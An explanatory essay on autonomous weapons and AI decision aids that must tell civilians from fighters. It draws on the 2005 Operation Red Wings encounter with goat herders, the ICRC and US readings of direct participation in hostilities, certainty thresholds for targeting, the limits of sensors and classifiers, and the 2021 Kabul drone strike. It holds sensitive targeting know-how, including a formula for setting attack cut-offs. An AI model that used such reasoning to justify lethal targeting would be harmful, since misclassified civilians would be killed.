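# The limits of autonomous weapons and targeting AI where civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart, with the 2005 Operation Red Wings case as an example

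## The 2005 encounter and the kinds of machine in question

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. When either kind of machine deals with people, its usefulness depends largely on whether it can tell a fighter from a civilian. Under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, the rule of distinction permits attacks on fighters and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians as such.

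Uniforms help soldiers tell fighters from civilians. In an irregular conflict, soldiers fight groups that wear no uniform and live among civilians, which makes the two much harder to tell apart. Newsday reported that Pashtun goat herders and woodcutters in the Shuryek valley in eastern Afghanistan lived off rocky soil and sometimes took money from warlords to shoot at American troops or give away their positions. A man could herd goats on most days and work for a warlord on a few, and his clothes would not show which he was doing.

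Four US Navy SEALs, members of the Navy's special operations force, met this difficulty on a mountain above that valley on 28 June 2005, when three unarmed goat herders walked into their hiding place. The team let the herders go. A militia attacked soon afterwards, and 19 Americans died that day. No artificial intelligence was involved, but the case is still a good test of what an AI system would have to do. The SEALs could see the herders clearly and talked to them, so the difficulty did not come from slow reactions or poor eyesight, which a machine might fix.

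### From the landing to the rescue

The operation's correct name is Red Wings. The Marine battalion that planned it took the name from the Detroit ice hockey team. The misspelling "Redwing" spread through press reports and the subtitle of *Lone Survivor*, the 2007 memoir by Marcus Luttrell, the only member of the SEAL team who survived.

The most detailed account from outside the team is by Ed Darack, a freelance writer and photographer who had accompanied the battalion in Afghanistan. Kummer (2014) reprinted his article on the operation in *U.S. Marines in Afghanistan, 2001–2009*, an official anthology. The target was Ahmad Shah, who led a little-known militia of fewer than 20 men from a base high on Sawtalo Sar, a mountain between the Korengal and Shuryek valleys. The Marines wanted to disrupt the militia before Afghanistan's parliamentary elections that September. They had planned to send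 six scout-snipers on foot at night to find and identify Shah before a larger force flew in. The larger force needed special operations helicopters, which the special operations command would lend only if its own ground troops carried out the first two phases. Four SEALs were therefore assigned the reconnaissance: Lieutenant Michael Murphy, the team leader, and Petty Officers Matthew Axelson, Danny Dietz and Luttrell.

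A helicopter dropped the team off near the summit late on 27 June, within a mile of a populated area, and local people found them late the next morning. Soldiers call the discovery of a hidden team a compromise. It is a soft compromise when unarmed civilians find the team, as happened here, and a hard one, as Darack explains it, when the other side is trying to kill the team.

The account of what happened next comes from Luttrell. In 2016, Newsweek retold the memoir's version, in which a herder stumbled across Luttrell among the rocks and fallen trees around noon, followed by two more herders, one a teenager, with about 100 goats. *SEALs did right, but paid high price* (Cole, 2007) gives the boy's age as about 14. The SEALs questioned all three but "couldn't get anything out of them", Luttrell said in the interview behind NHPR's *A Former Navy SEAL Questions Rules of War*. This made him uneasy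 because villagers were often forthcoming. The team tried and failed to reach headquarters, discussed what to do and released the herders.

Shah and his men attacked from higher ground with rifles, a light machine gun, rocket-propelled grenades and possibly a mortar, and drove the team down a gulch on the Shuryek side of the mountain. The SEALs tried to reach their operations centre by satellite, first with a radio and then with a phone. Darack reports that both attempts failed. Luttrell says Murphy finally got through by moving to a rock in the open, and that this exposure led to his death. Axelson and Dietz also died.

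Hours later a rescue force took off. The Marine battalion's air officer had asked that no helicopter try to put troops on the ground until someone had positively identified a member of the team, by sight or by radio, and the pilots had agreed. Nobody managed to do so, but one crew tried to put troops on the ground anyway, and one of Shah's men hit the helicopter with a rocket-propelled grenade. All 16 people on board died, eight SEALs and eight Army aviators.

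Luttrell, badly injured, escaped down the mountain and the next day met a group of villagers. He did not know whether they were friends or enemies. "I almost killed three of them," he said in the NHPR interview, adding that he did not know why he had held his fire. The villagers saved his life. Mohammad Gulab, a timber worker, sheltered him with other villagers' help under Pashtunwali, the Pashtun code of honour, and they refused to give him up to the militia. One villager carried a note from Luttrell to a Marine base about eight miles away. American forces recovered him five days after the villagers took him in, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2011).

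The second meeting gets less attention than the first, but any test of identification should include it. Luttrell distrusted both groups of strangers. He was wrong about the villagers, and if he had acted on his suspicion, he would have killed some of the people who were about to rescue him.

### What the sources disagree about

Luttrell is the only American who could describe the time between the discovery and the first shots. He is the only source for the questioning of the herders, the failed call before their release, the lack of rope and the course of the discussion, and several of these details appear only in his memoir. Gulab, who was not on the mountain, gives some support for the basic outline. He told Newsweek he had heard from other villagers that the militiamen found the Americans deliberating about the herders and waited until the herders had gone.

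The memoir's accuracy is disputed. Patrick Robinson, a British novelist, wrote the text from interviews that he did not record. The Navy reviewed the manuscript and endorsed it as accurate, according to Darack, who found it full of errors. Years later Luttrell described the book on a podcast as "an assignment" from his superiors. The newsletter article *Marcus Luttrell comes clean about Lone Survivor* contrasts that remark with the account of his book lawyer, Alan Schwartz, who said that Luttrell came to him through a mutual, non-military contact. Another of Luttrell's lawyers, Tony Buzbee, told Newsweek that everything in the memoir is "absolutely true". Darack's account also reflects one side, since the people he contacted were mostly Marine officers and the SEALs' public affairs office did not respond to him.

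The best-known dispute is over whether the men voted on killing the herders. The Butler Eagle quotes a passage from the memoir in which Axelson wanted to kill them, Dietz was noncommittal, and Murphy told Luttrell he would go along with whatever Luttrell chose. Luttrell chose to release them, and Murphy counted two votes to one with an abstention. Murphy's father, Daniel, rejected this account. He told Michael Rothfeld of Newsday that Luttrell had given the family a different version in their kitchen in 2005, in which Michael Murphy was adamant that he would not kill innocent people. "Michael wouldn't put that up for committee," the father said, in remarks reproduced in a blog post also titled *Lone Survivor* (2007). In the memoir, Luttrell suggests that he softened the story on that visit and told Murphy's mother what she asked to hear.

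A Navy spokesman, Lieutenant Steve Ruh, also doubted the vote. He told Army Times in 2007 that the senior man on a team has the final authority and that he had never heard of such a vote in his 14 years in the Navy. Ruh was describing custom, and the father was judging from his son's character. Luttrell's own inconsistency is stronger evidence. Besides the 2005 version, he gave a later 60 Minutes interview in which, Newsweek noted, he appeared to indicate that Murphy alone decided. In 2014 Daniel Murphy told Smithtown Matters that his son was talking the matter through but had already made up his mind. If Murphy asked for his men's opinions but made the decision himself, that would fit most of the testimony, and one of the men could later have remembered the discussion as a vote.

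The sources also disagree about how long the herders had been gone when the shooting started. Darack puts the ambush within about an hour of when the herders came upon the SEALs. In Luttrell's memoir, more than an hour and a half passes after the herders' release before the SEALs see armed men above them. Cole puts the attack "within hours". The gap between Darack and Luttrell is wider than it looks, because the questioning and discussion took place between the discovery and the release. If Gulab's version is right, the militiamen were already close by while the SEALs talked, and the length of the interval is weak evidence of whether the herders informed anyone.

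On the number of attackers the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

| Attackers | Who gave the number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Count from the militia's two videos, in Newsweek | Men visible on camera, so a minimum |
| 8–10 | Darack | The videos, with phone and radio intercepts |
| 20 | US command in Afghanistan | First public figure |
| 20–35 | Luttrell's official after-action report | His own estimate, soon after the fight |
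| 30–40 | Murphy's Medal of Honor citation; Luttrell on 60 Minutes | No separate count known |
| More than 50 | Navy's summary of action for the same medal | No separate count known |
| 80–200 | *Lone Survivor* | Luttrell's recollection, as Robinson wrote it |

The low figures for enemy fighters have the best support, because they come from footage and intercepts rather than the memory of a man under fire. Patrick Kinser, a former Marine officer who took part in the operation, told Newsweek that it is hard to know how many people are shooting at you in a firefight, and that there were not even 35 enemy fighters in the whole Korengal valley that day. Casualty claims vary just as widely. Naval Special Warfare Command estimated 35 Taliban dead, while Andrew MacMannis, a former Marine colonel who helped plan the mission and was there for the search, said there were no reports of any enemy casualties.

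These gaps make it hard to use the case to evaluate a machine. To score a system's forecast of what would follow the release, an evaluator needs to know what did follow, how soon, and with how many men. For Red Wings, the best-known case of its kind, the evaluator has only ranges.

### Kill, hold or release

The SEALs were safe and able to do their job only while nobody knew where they were. Once the herders had seen them, the team saw three choices, because the herders could be killed, held under guard, or released and free to talk. The team could combine any of these choices with moving to another position, but moving would not change what the herders knew.

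Killing the herders would have kept them from talking but would not have hidden what had happened. In the memoir, Murphy names the goats as the main problem, "because they can't be hidden". A hundred goats wandering without their herders would raise the suspicions of anyone who came looking. The SEALs also expected to be charged with murder if the killings came out.

In the NHPR interview, Luttrell mentioned two ways of holding the herders: tying them up and taking them along, or tying them up and leaving them. According to the memoir, the team had no rope. Both statements can be true, since people discuss options they lack the means to carry out. But the claim about the rope deserves more caution than the one about the goats, because it rules out the one course between killing and releasing the herders, and Luttrell is the only source for it. Without rope, some of the four would have had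 to guard three people, and the goats would still have drawn attention. Holding the herders would also only have gained time, which helps only if someone is coming, and the team had not been able to reach headquarters.

Releasing the three people required no equipment or guard, but they knew the team's position and were then free to walk to a settlement, in an area where some residents sold that kind of information.

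A working connection would have changed all three options, because Murphy could have asked for orders or a helicopter. Darack writes that during planning the Marines had recommended that the SEALs carry a sturdier, heavier radio. The team could not reach headquarters that morning, and it could not have reached software on a distant server either. Software on a device in a rucksack would have worked, but only with whatever the team had loaded before it left, and the enemy could have captured the device. Shah's men took almost all of the team's gear, including a laptop with classified files on an intact hard drive.

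### What makes a weapon autonomous

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator watches and can override also count, as long as they do not need the operator's input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person selects each target. The definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence.

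In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war, defined autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. According to the paper, a person activates or launches the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensor data match a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing it is to hit. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

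The two definitions give the same answer for most weapons, but the Pentagon's emphasizes what the operator still has to do, while the committee's emphasizes what the user no longer knows. An anti-personnel mine illustrates the committee's point. Its "profile" is pressure on a plate, so on that hillside it would have detonated under a SEAL, a herder or possibly a goat. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive, but in the committee's terms a mine is a very crude relative of the autonomous weapon. A modern system would use cameras and a trained classifier instead of a pressure plate, but it would still attack when it detected a match with a profile written or trained before the herders appeared.

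Neither definition covers decision aids, because a person selects the target. These aids include a map that shows where friendly troops are, an alarm that goes off when something moves on a slope, and a program that estimates how likely a given man is to belong to a militia or suggests what to do about him. Software of the last kind may influence the outcome nearly as much as a weapon that fires by itself if the person who receives the advice cannot check it.

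### Four things a machine might do

"Select and engage" covers four tasks: detecting a person, judging who the person is, choosing a response and carrying it out. Considering each task separately makes the encounter on Sawtalo Sar easier to analyse.

Detection, which means registering that someone is there without judging who it is, is the least demanding task a machine could have done for the team in 2005. By Luttrell's account the team did badly at this, since the first herder came upon him before the SEALs could avoid the meeting. A sensor on the slope below might have given them a few minutes' warning, perhaps enough to move out of the herders' path and avoid having to decide what to do with them.

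Judging who a person is means assigning them a status, such as fighter or civilian, based on the available evidence. The SEALs had better evidence than most sensors will ever provide. They could see up close that the three people herding goats were unarmed, and they questioned them. The herders looked like civilians, but the SEALs had a bad feeling about them. Later that day, the rescue crews had to make the same kind of judgment about the SEALs, but had no evidence because nobody could see or hear the team.

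Even if Murphy had known for certain that all three herders were civilians, he would still have had to choose between holding and releasing them. That choice depended on the goats, the missing rope, the dead radio and where the herders were likely to go next. Some of these are facts about the team's own situation, which no picture of the herders contains. He also had to weigh one set of lives against another. Luttrell, who was there, called the release the stupidest decision he ever made and also said he was still not sure whether it was right.

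The soldiers could have shot the herders, tied them up, guarded them or stepped aside to let them pass. A weapon can only fire or hold fire. The other responses require hands and a way to make the herders understand what the soldiers want.

An autonomous weapon performs all four tasks with no person in between. In the simplest such weapons, judging who someone is and deciding to fire are a single step, because the weapon fires at whatever matches its target profile. A decision aid may only detect people, or it may also judge who they are or recommend a response, but a person takes the last step. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next, since a camera system that finds every person on a mountainside, in any light, may still be unable to tell a herder from a lookout.

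## Deciding in law whether a person may be attacked

The rule of distinction protects civilians from attack, but a civilian loses that protection while he takes a direct part in the fighting. He does not lose it for his opinions or for trouble he could cause later. A fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is also protected. A program that labels people as fighters or civilians has to apply the same test.

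The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held five meetings with about 50 legal experts between 2003 and 2008 to work out what the test means in practice. It published the resulting *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* in 2009, four years after Operation Red Wings. The guidance does not bind states, but most later arguments start from it.

### Which rules bound the United States in 2005

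The clearest wording of the test is in the two 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Protocol I covers wars between states. Its Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who is neither a member of the armed forces nor one of the inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. It also requires troops to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Protocol II covers conflicts between a government and organised armed groups. Its Article 13 repeats that phrase, but the protocol does not define a civilian. According to the ICRC, the drafters had a definition but dropped it in a last-minute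 effort to simplify the text.

The United States has signed but not ratified the two protocols, so they did not bind it as treaties. It was a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. By 2005 its troops were fighting insurgents with the Afghan government's consent, which lawyers usually classify as a non-international armed conflict. Only one article of the Conventions, common Article 3, is devoted to such conflicts. It protects people who take no active part in the hostilities, but lawyers generally read it as a rule about humane treatment, not about whom to attack.

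The limits on whom the SEALs could attack therefore came mainly from customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. These rules bind states even without a treaty. According to the ICRC, custom in both kinds of conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to do everything feasible to verify a target. Civilians lose their protection while they participate directly in hostilities. Neither treaties nor state practice had settled whether members of armed groups, such as insurgents, stop being civilians or remain civilians who have temporarily lost their protection. The United States also denied, in a manual it issued ten years after the operation, that custom included any presumption of civilian status.

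### What counts as a direct part in hostilities

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC treats it as a specific act, not a trait of a person, and requires the act to meet three criteria: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

An act reaches the threshold of harm if it can reasonably be expected to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack, even if the harm never occurs. The person need not fire a weapon; sabotage, clearing the enemy's mines and passing on targeting information are all enough. Failing to help does not reach the threshold. The ICRC says this applies to a civilian who refuses to serve as an informant or scout, whatever his reasons. Luttrell was uneasy because the herders told the team nothing, but their silence did not count against them in law.

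Direct causation means that the act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does. The second half of the rule exists because modern attacks involve many people. In a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the one who relays the order both take a direct part, although neither fires the missile. People who finance a war, make its weapons or feed its fighters do not take a direct part, even if the fighting could not go on without them, because they only build up the capacity to do harm. The same task can count or not depending on context. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly participating directly, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port is not, although the two could look identical in a photograph.

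Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that autonomous software creates a gap in the direct causation criterion. Suppose a civilian gives a hacking system a broad goal and walks away, and the system then works out what to attack and how. His act does not cause the harm in one step, and no other person carries out an operation that it could be part of. The criterion would then put him in the same category as a weapons researcher. Someone who lays a mine, by contrast, takes a direct part in hostilities because he has already built the decisive choices into the device. Saito and colleagues therefore want the classification to depend on how much of the attack a person had fixed when he launched the system.

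Belligerent nexus means that the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. A herder who stole the team's radio to sell it would harm a military operation, but he would not be participating in hostilities. Nor would a herder who grabbed a rifle because the soldiers were about to kill him unlawfully, since the ICRC excludes self-defence against violence that the law of war prohibits. In another ICRC example, refugees who block a road as they flee are not participating. They delay an army as effectively as villagers who block the road to cover the insurgents' retreat, and a camera would record a crowd in both cases.

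### Members of armed groups and the words "for such time"

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only while the act lasts. The ICRC counts specific preparations and the journeys to and from the place as part of the act. The act ends when the person has separated himself from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and going back to other work. He then regains protection, but loses it again if he fights the next week, a pattern lawyers call the revolving door.

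The rule is different for members of an organised armed group. They cease to be civilians while they have what the ICRC calls a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. Troops may attack such a person at any time, including when he is visiting relatives or herding goats. Someone recruited, trained and equipped by the group to fight can have this function before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not have it, nor do people who smuggle or make weapons outside specific military operations.

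A uniform or certain weapons may show that a person has a combat function. Repeated attacks may also show this if the circumstances suggest a continuing role. The ICRC rejects abstract affiliation and family ties as criteria because they are prone to error and abuse. This seriously restricts software, since data on kinship and contacts is easier to collect than evidence of what a man does for a group.

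Some herders in the Shuryek valley sometimes worked for a warlord. Under the ICRC's reading, a herder who only fought now and then would still be a civilian, and soldiers could attack him only while he was fighting. If he had joined the militia and kept goats on the side, they could attack him at any time.

### Objections to the ICRC's reading

Critics think this scheme favours irregular fighters. The enemy may attack an army cook at any time because he is a soldier, but an insurgent group's cook is a civilian under the ICRC's reading. Kenneth Watkin, a former Judge Advocate General of the Canadian forces, made this objection in 2010 and argued that people who do a group's logistics and intelligence work should also count as members. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who had written a paper for the expert meetings, thought the ICRC's criteria for direct participation were too narrow.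 He would have included people who assemble improvised bombs, for example. The ICRC's footnotes show that the experts at its meetings also disagreed about bomb makers, and about civilians who volunteer as human shields.

The US also defines direct participation in hostilities more broadly than the ICRC does. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the view of the ICRC, a private organisation, with that of the US, a state that had by then been fighting for over fifteen years. The US view is set out in the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015. Under the Manual, whether an act counts as direct participation depends on its circumstances, not on the ICRC's three fixed criteria. Direct participation includes acts that contribute effectively and substantially to an enemy's ability to fight. The Manual does not recognise "revolving-door" protection,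 under which people who participate repeatedly would regain protection from attack between acts.

The ICRC's answer is mostly that members of armed groups are hard to identify. States register their soldiers and put them in uniform, so membership of an army is visible. Armed groups usually do neither, so a soldier allowed to attack all of a group's helpers would have to tell its cook from a villager who gave it a meal. On the revolving door, the ICRC argues that nobody can reliably predict what a civilian will do next, even if he has fought before. It also accepts part of the criticism, since it does not let members of armed groups regain protection between attacks, so that they cannot be "farmers by day and fighters by night".

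This answer is more convincing for troops who meet strangers than for planners with a file on a known man. Experts at the meetings pointed out that forces reacting to an attack usually lack intelligence about a person's role, so in practice they can respond only to what he is doing. The SEALs lacked it about the herders too, and a broader definition of membership would not have given them more information. But the disagreement matters for software that holds months of data on someone. If a villager regularly gives a militia general information about American movements, a program built on the ICRC's criteria should label him a civilian, while one built on Watkin's could label him a fighter. Better sensors would not resolve the difference, so whoever commissions the program has to choose a legal theory.

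Another dispute concerns how much force soldiers may use against a person they have established is a lawful target. The ICRC thinks that they may use no more than they actually need, and that they should give him a chance to surrender if there is manifestly no need to kill him. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) reject this in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*. They argue that soldiers who have positively identified someone as a member of an enemy group may use deadly force until he surrenders, is captured or is too badly wounded to fight, because soldiers need clear rules and hesitation gets them killed. The two positions are closer than they sound, because no expert at the ICRC's meetings claimed that soldiers must accept extra risk to spare a lawful target.

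### Six versions of the herders

The ICRC warns that its examples only illustrate principles and do not decide particular cases. With that caveat, its criteria give these results for a herder on Sawtalo Sar.

| What the team knows about him | May it attack him? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He is herding goats | No | He has committed no hostile act |
| He sympathises with the Taliban | No | An opinion is not an act |
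| He carries a radio | No | Having a radio does no harm |
| He is telling militiamen where the team is so that they can attack it | Yes, while he does so | He is supplying information for a specific attack |
| The militia has posted him as a lookout for an ambush | Yes, while he is on watch, or at any time if this is his standing role | He is part of a specific operation |
| The militia has forced him to report or keep watch | Usually yes | The purpose of the act counts, and his motive does not |

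The answer changes between the third and fourth rows, when the herder uses the radio to help an attack. To recognize this, the team would have to know what he was saying and to whom. A man who tells his brother by radio that he has seen Americans on the mountain may look the same as an informer and use the same words. Participants at the expert meetings discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show attackers where they were. They thought her conduct should count as direct participation if the information was important enough to the attack. Looking into a building is ordinary, and it became a hostile act only because of who received the information and what they did with it.

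A lookout is an easier case in law. The ICRC says that he certainly takes a direct part in an ambush, even if it would have succeeded without him. He is harder for an observer to identify, because herders also spend much of the day on high ground watching what moves below them. His presence on a ridge would therefore not help to tell him from a herder, but seeing him signal to armed men or hearing a fighter give him instructions would help.

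In the ICRC's view, even civilians whom a group forces to take part may lose protection, and so may children too young for lawful recruitment. A boy of 14 whom the militia had threatened into reporting the team's position would be a lawful target while he was doing it, though the ICRC's limit on unnecessary force would still apply. The ICRC makes exceptions for people under complete physical control and for people who do not know what role they are playing, such as a driver unaware of a bomb in his vehicle. The herder would therefore keep his protection if militiamen secretly followed the goats to find the Americans.

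The SEALs worried that the herders would inform on them later, which the table leaves out because the herders had not yet done it. The ICRC test does require a forecast of whether harm is likely, but only harm from something a person is already doing, not a forecast of what he will decide to do. A program could easily confuse the two, because both are probabilities of an attack on the team. Even a 90% chance that the herders would talk would not have made them participants while they were sitting in front of the SEALs.

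Whether a herder may be attacked is less clear once he has set off. The ICRC counts the journey to a hostile act as part of the act if the person sets out with a specific operation in mind, so a man walking down the mountain to guide Shah's fighters to the team might already have lost his protection. But a man walking home would take the same path, and the ICRC requires soldiers to judge the purpose of an act from facts they can verify and to presume he is protected if those facts fit both explanations.

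### How sure an attacker has to be

This presumption is part of Protocol I, and the ICRC applies it both to whether a person is a civilian and to whether a civilian is participating in hostilities. The 2015 US Manual rejected it. A post in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series on the blog Articles of War about changes to the Manual, quotes the 2015 Manual's statement that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The concern was that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law.

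The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that he is a military objective. Under the new text, this presumption is the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement. The Pentagon added that the law of war does not prevent commanders from acting quickly on their good-faith assessment of the information they have. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, thought the revision significantly changed the Pentagon's interpretation of the law but left confusion about how to apply it. The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the Manual again.

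Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon has also cut staff who helped commanders avoid harming civilians. A Central Command memo had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026).

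None of these texts gives a numerical threshold for certainty. A military lawyer writing in Articles of War objected that, under the 2023 revision, legal advisers have to tell commanders to presume civilian status in case of doubt but cannot tell them how much certainty overcomes the presumption. He wrote that doubt almost always exists and that every practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change. American troops already used a non-numerical standard called positive identification. A card that US ground forces carried in Iraq in 2003 defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The ICRC also gives no figure, but asks for the level of certainty that soldiers can reasonably achieve given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to their own side or to civilians.

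A person can apply a standard like this without stating a percentage, but a program that acts on a probability needs a cut-off. One way to derive it is to assign a value *c* to the harm of attacking a civilian and a value *f* to the harm of sparing a fighter. If *p* is the probability that the person is a lawful target, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*c* from attacking and *pf* from holding fire. Attacking has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *f*). The cut-off is 90% if attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

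No treaty or manual supplies the ratio in the formula, so the designer or the commander has to choose it. If a commander thought that sparing a fighter would be four times as bad for his unit as killing a civilian, the cut-off would fall to 20%, and the program would recommend attacking people who were probably civilians, which is very hard to reconcile with the legal presumption of civilian status. The formula also treats attacking and holding fire as the only options, although the duty to take feasible precautions may require the attacker to wait or look again. It works only if *p* is accurate, which depends on the error rates of the classifier that produces it.

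### Why hostile intent is a different rule

American troops may also fire in self-defence at anyone who shows hostile intent, regardless of whether that person is a fighter or a civilian participant. This rule comes from the US standing rules of engagement, the armed forces' general orders on the use of force. The version in force during Red Wings dates from 13 June 2005, fifteen days before the SEALs met the herders. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes its definition of hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force". The rules set no time limit for "imminent" and specify only that it does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous.

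The ICRC's experts agreed that hostile intent is not a term of the law of war and warned against using it to define direct participation. A person can show hostile intent without participating in hostilities, or participate without showing it. A lookout who reports a patrol's position from a distant ridge is participating in hostilities, although he is not about to use force. A bandit who raises a rifle to rob the same patrol shows hostile intent, and the soldiers may defend themselves, but he is not participating in hostilities because he is not supporting a party to the conflict. Rules of engagement can also forbid an attack that the law of war would allow.

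The unarmed herders were not threatening to use force. A team that expected them to alert the militia might still argue that the militia's use of force was imminent. The standing rules do not clearly exclude this argument, since they set no time limit on what counts as imminent. The argument fails under the ICRC's test because the herders had not done anything hostile.

Mistakes about hostile intent have probably killed many civilians, although nobody has published a count. The Harvard clinic examined UN figures for three kinds of operation in Afghanistan that often depend on judging hostile intent: encounters at checkpoints and convoys, search raids, and air strikes. These operations killed 2,050 civilians from 2008 to 2013, about 70% of the civilian deaths that the UN attributed to pro-government forces. The clinic blames both the vague rule and poor preparation. Several veterans told it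 they had received little or no training on hostile intent, and some said their cultural training should have covered more of the common local behaviour that soldiers can mistake for a threat.

Software should therefore apply these rules separately. Direct participation depends on what an act contributes to the fighting, and hostile intent depends on whether someone is about to use force. A single "threat score" would mix the two and could rate a frightened man with a rifle above a calm lookout with a radio. The self-defence rule also varies. The clinic found the American definition of "imminent" broader than NATO's and earlier American versions, so software written for one force could be wrong for its allies. The programmer would also have to define "imminent" in seconds, minutes or hours, which the American rules have left open since 2005.

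## What sensors and classifiers can tell about a person

Any legal standard of certainty depends on an estimate of how likely a person is to be a lawful target. A targeting system builds that estimate from sensor data in several steps. It starts by detecting things a person with binoculars could confirm, such as a rifle or a route. In later steps, it infers what the person does for an armed group and what they intend, which no sensor records.

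### From an image to a label

The system first detects objects. Engineers train a detector on thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around objects. The detector then draws boxes on new images and gives each box a confidence score. Its performance depends heavily on how many pixels an object fills. If each pixel of a drone's image covers ten centimetres, a rifle 90 centimetres long appears nine pixels long and less than one pixel wide. A herder's staff makes a similar thin line. A longer lens helps, unless a tree or a blanket hides the object.

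Tracking software joins the boxes from successive frames into a path. Mistakes happen when people cross, bunch together or pass under cover, because the software then has to match each person who emerges to an earlier path. The path looks unbroken on the operator's screen even if the match is wrong. If each match has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that the software is still following the same man after ten such moments is about 60%.

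Object recognition software sorts what people carry into categories such as "rifle" or "tool", and similar programs classify actions such as digging or loading a car. Video rarely shows who someone is, so analysts or software link the person being tracked to records of calls, contacts, addresses and family ties.

Data is usually linked to a person through a phone, and a phone can change hands. Human Rights Watch (2024) reviewed four Israeli military tools and concluded that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person, especially in a war zone. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) said that people in Gaza lose their phones or give them to a friend or a wife.

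A scoring program then combines the linked records, which engineers call features, into one number. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system labels everyone who scores above it. For one of the herders on Sawtalo Sar, the steps might look like this.

| Step | Possible output | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | One person among about 100 animals | Look at the image |
| Tracking | He walked up from the valley this morning | Replay the video |
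| Object recognition | He is carrying something long and thin | Look from closer |
| Linking | A phone registered to a named man is nearby | Find out who is holding the phone |
| Score | 71 out of 100 | Find out what many people with this score really do |
| Threshold | "Fighter", because the cut-off is 70 | Find out what he does for the militia |

The system moves from measuring to inferring when it turns the linked records into a score. The earlier steps describe a body, an object or a phone, and a better sensor would make those descriptions more accurate. The score is about the man's function in an armed group or the purpose of his act. These are the legally relevant facts, and a sharper picture of the herder would not show either of them.

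The score may not be a probability. A score of 71 means a 71% chance only if about 71 of every 100 people who receive it turn out to be fighters. Engineers call such a score calibrated, and they can confirm that it is only by learning the true status of many people. Unless they have done this, a commander cannot tell whether a score meets a required level of certainty.

### Weapons, age, sex and movement

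A visible trait is evidence that someone is a fighter only if it is more common among fighters than among civilians. Suppose a valley has 5,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters, and 80% of the fighters and 20% of the other men carry a rifle on a given day. A system that recognised rifles perfectly would find 80 armed fighters and 980 armed civilians. Fewer than 8% of the armed men would be fighters, even though fighters were four times as likely as civilians to be armed.

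Sex is even weaker evidence. If every fighter is a man and half of all adults are men, learning that someone is a man only doubles the probability that he is a fighter. Where one adult in a hundred is a fighter, that probability rises from 1% to 2%. Age is hard to judge from the air and does not settle whether someone is a lawful target, since a boy can serve as a lookout. Movement is ambiguous because herders and lookouts use the same ridges, and a fighter on his way home takes the same path as his neighbours.

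Fighters can also change how they look. A militiaman who knows that drones watch for rifles can leave his at home and pose as a goatherd. His civilian neighbours have no reason to stop carrying rifles, so the system keeps flagging them.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

People also misread ordinary behaviour, even after hours of watching. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 160 Afghans. American staff expected another attack and had been told to look for a white Toyota Corolla, according to The Dallas Express's summary of a military investigation that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. Three days after the bombing they were watching a man who drove a white Corolla.

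The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of an American food charity. Common Dreams reported that he was carrying water containers, which the Americans mistook for explosives. A drone fired a missile at the car outside his home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Gnych and Purkiss (2021) write that the military first called the attack a "righteous strike" and admitted the mistake on 17 September, after three news organisations had investigated.

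The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors in execution but no negligence, according to the civilian-protection organisation CIVIC. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds that the targeting process took only about eight hours because the threat seemed imminent. Said thought this made it hard to do the careful analysis that would have caught the error.

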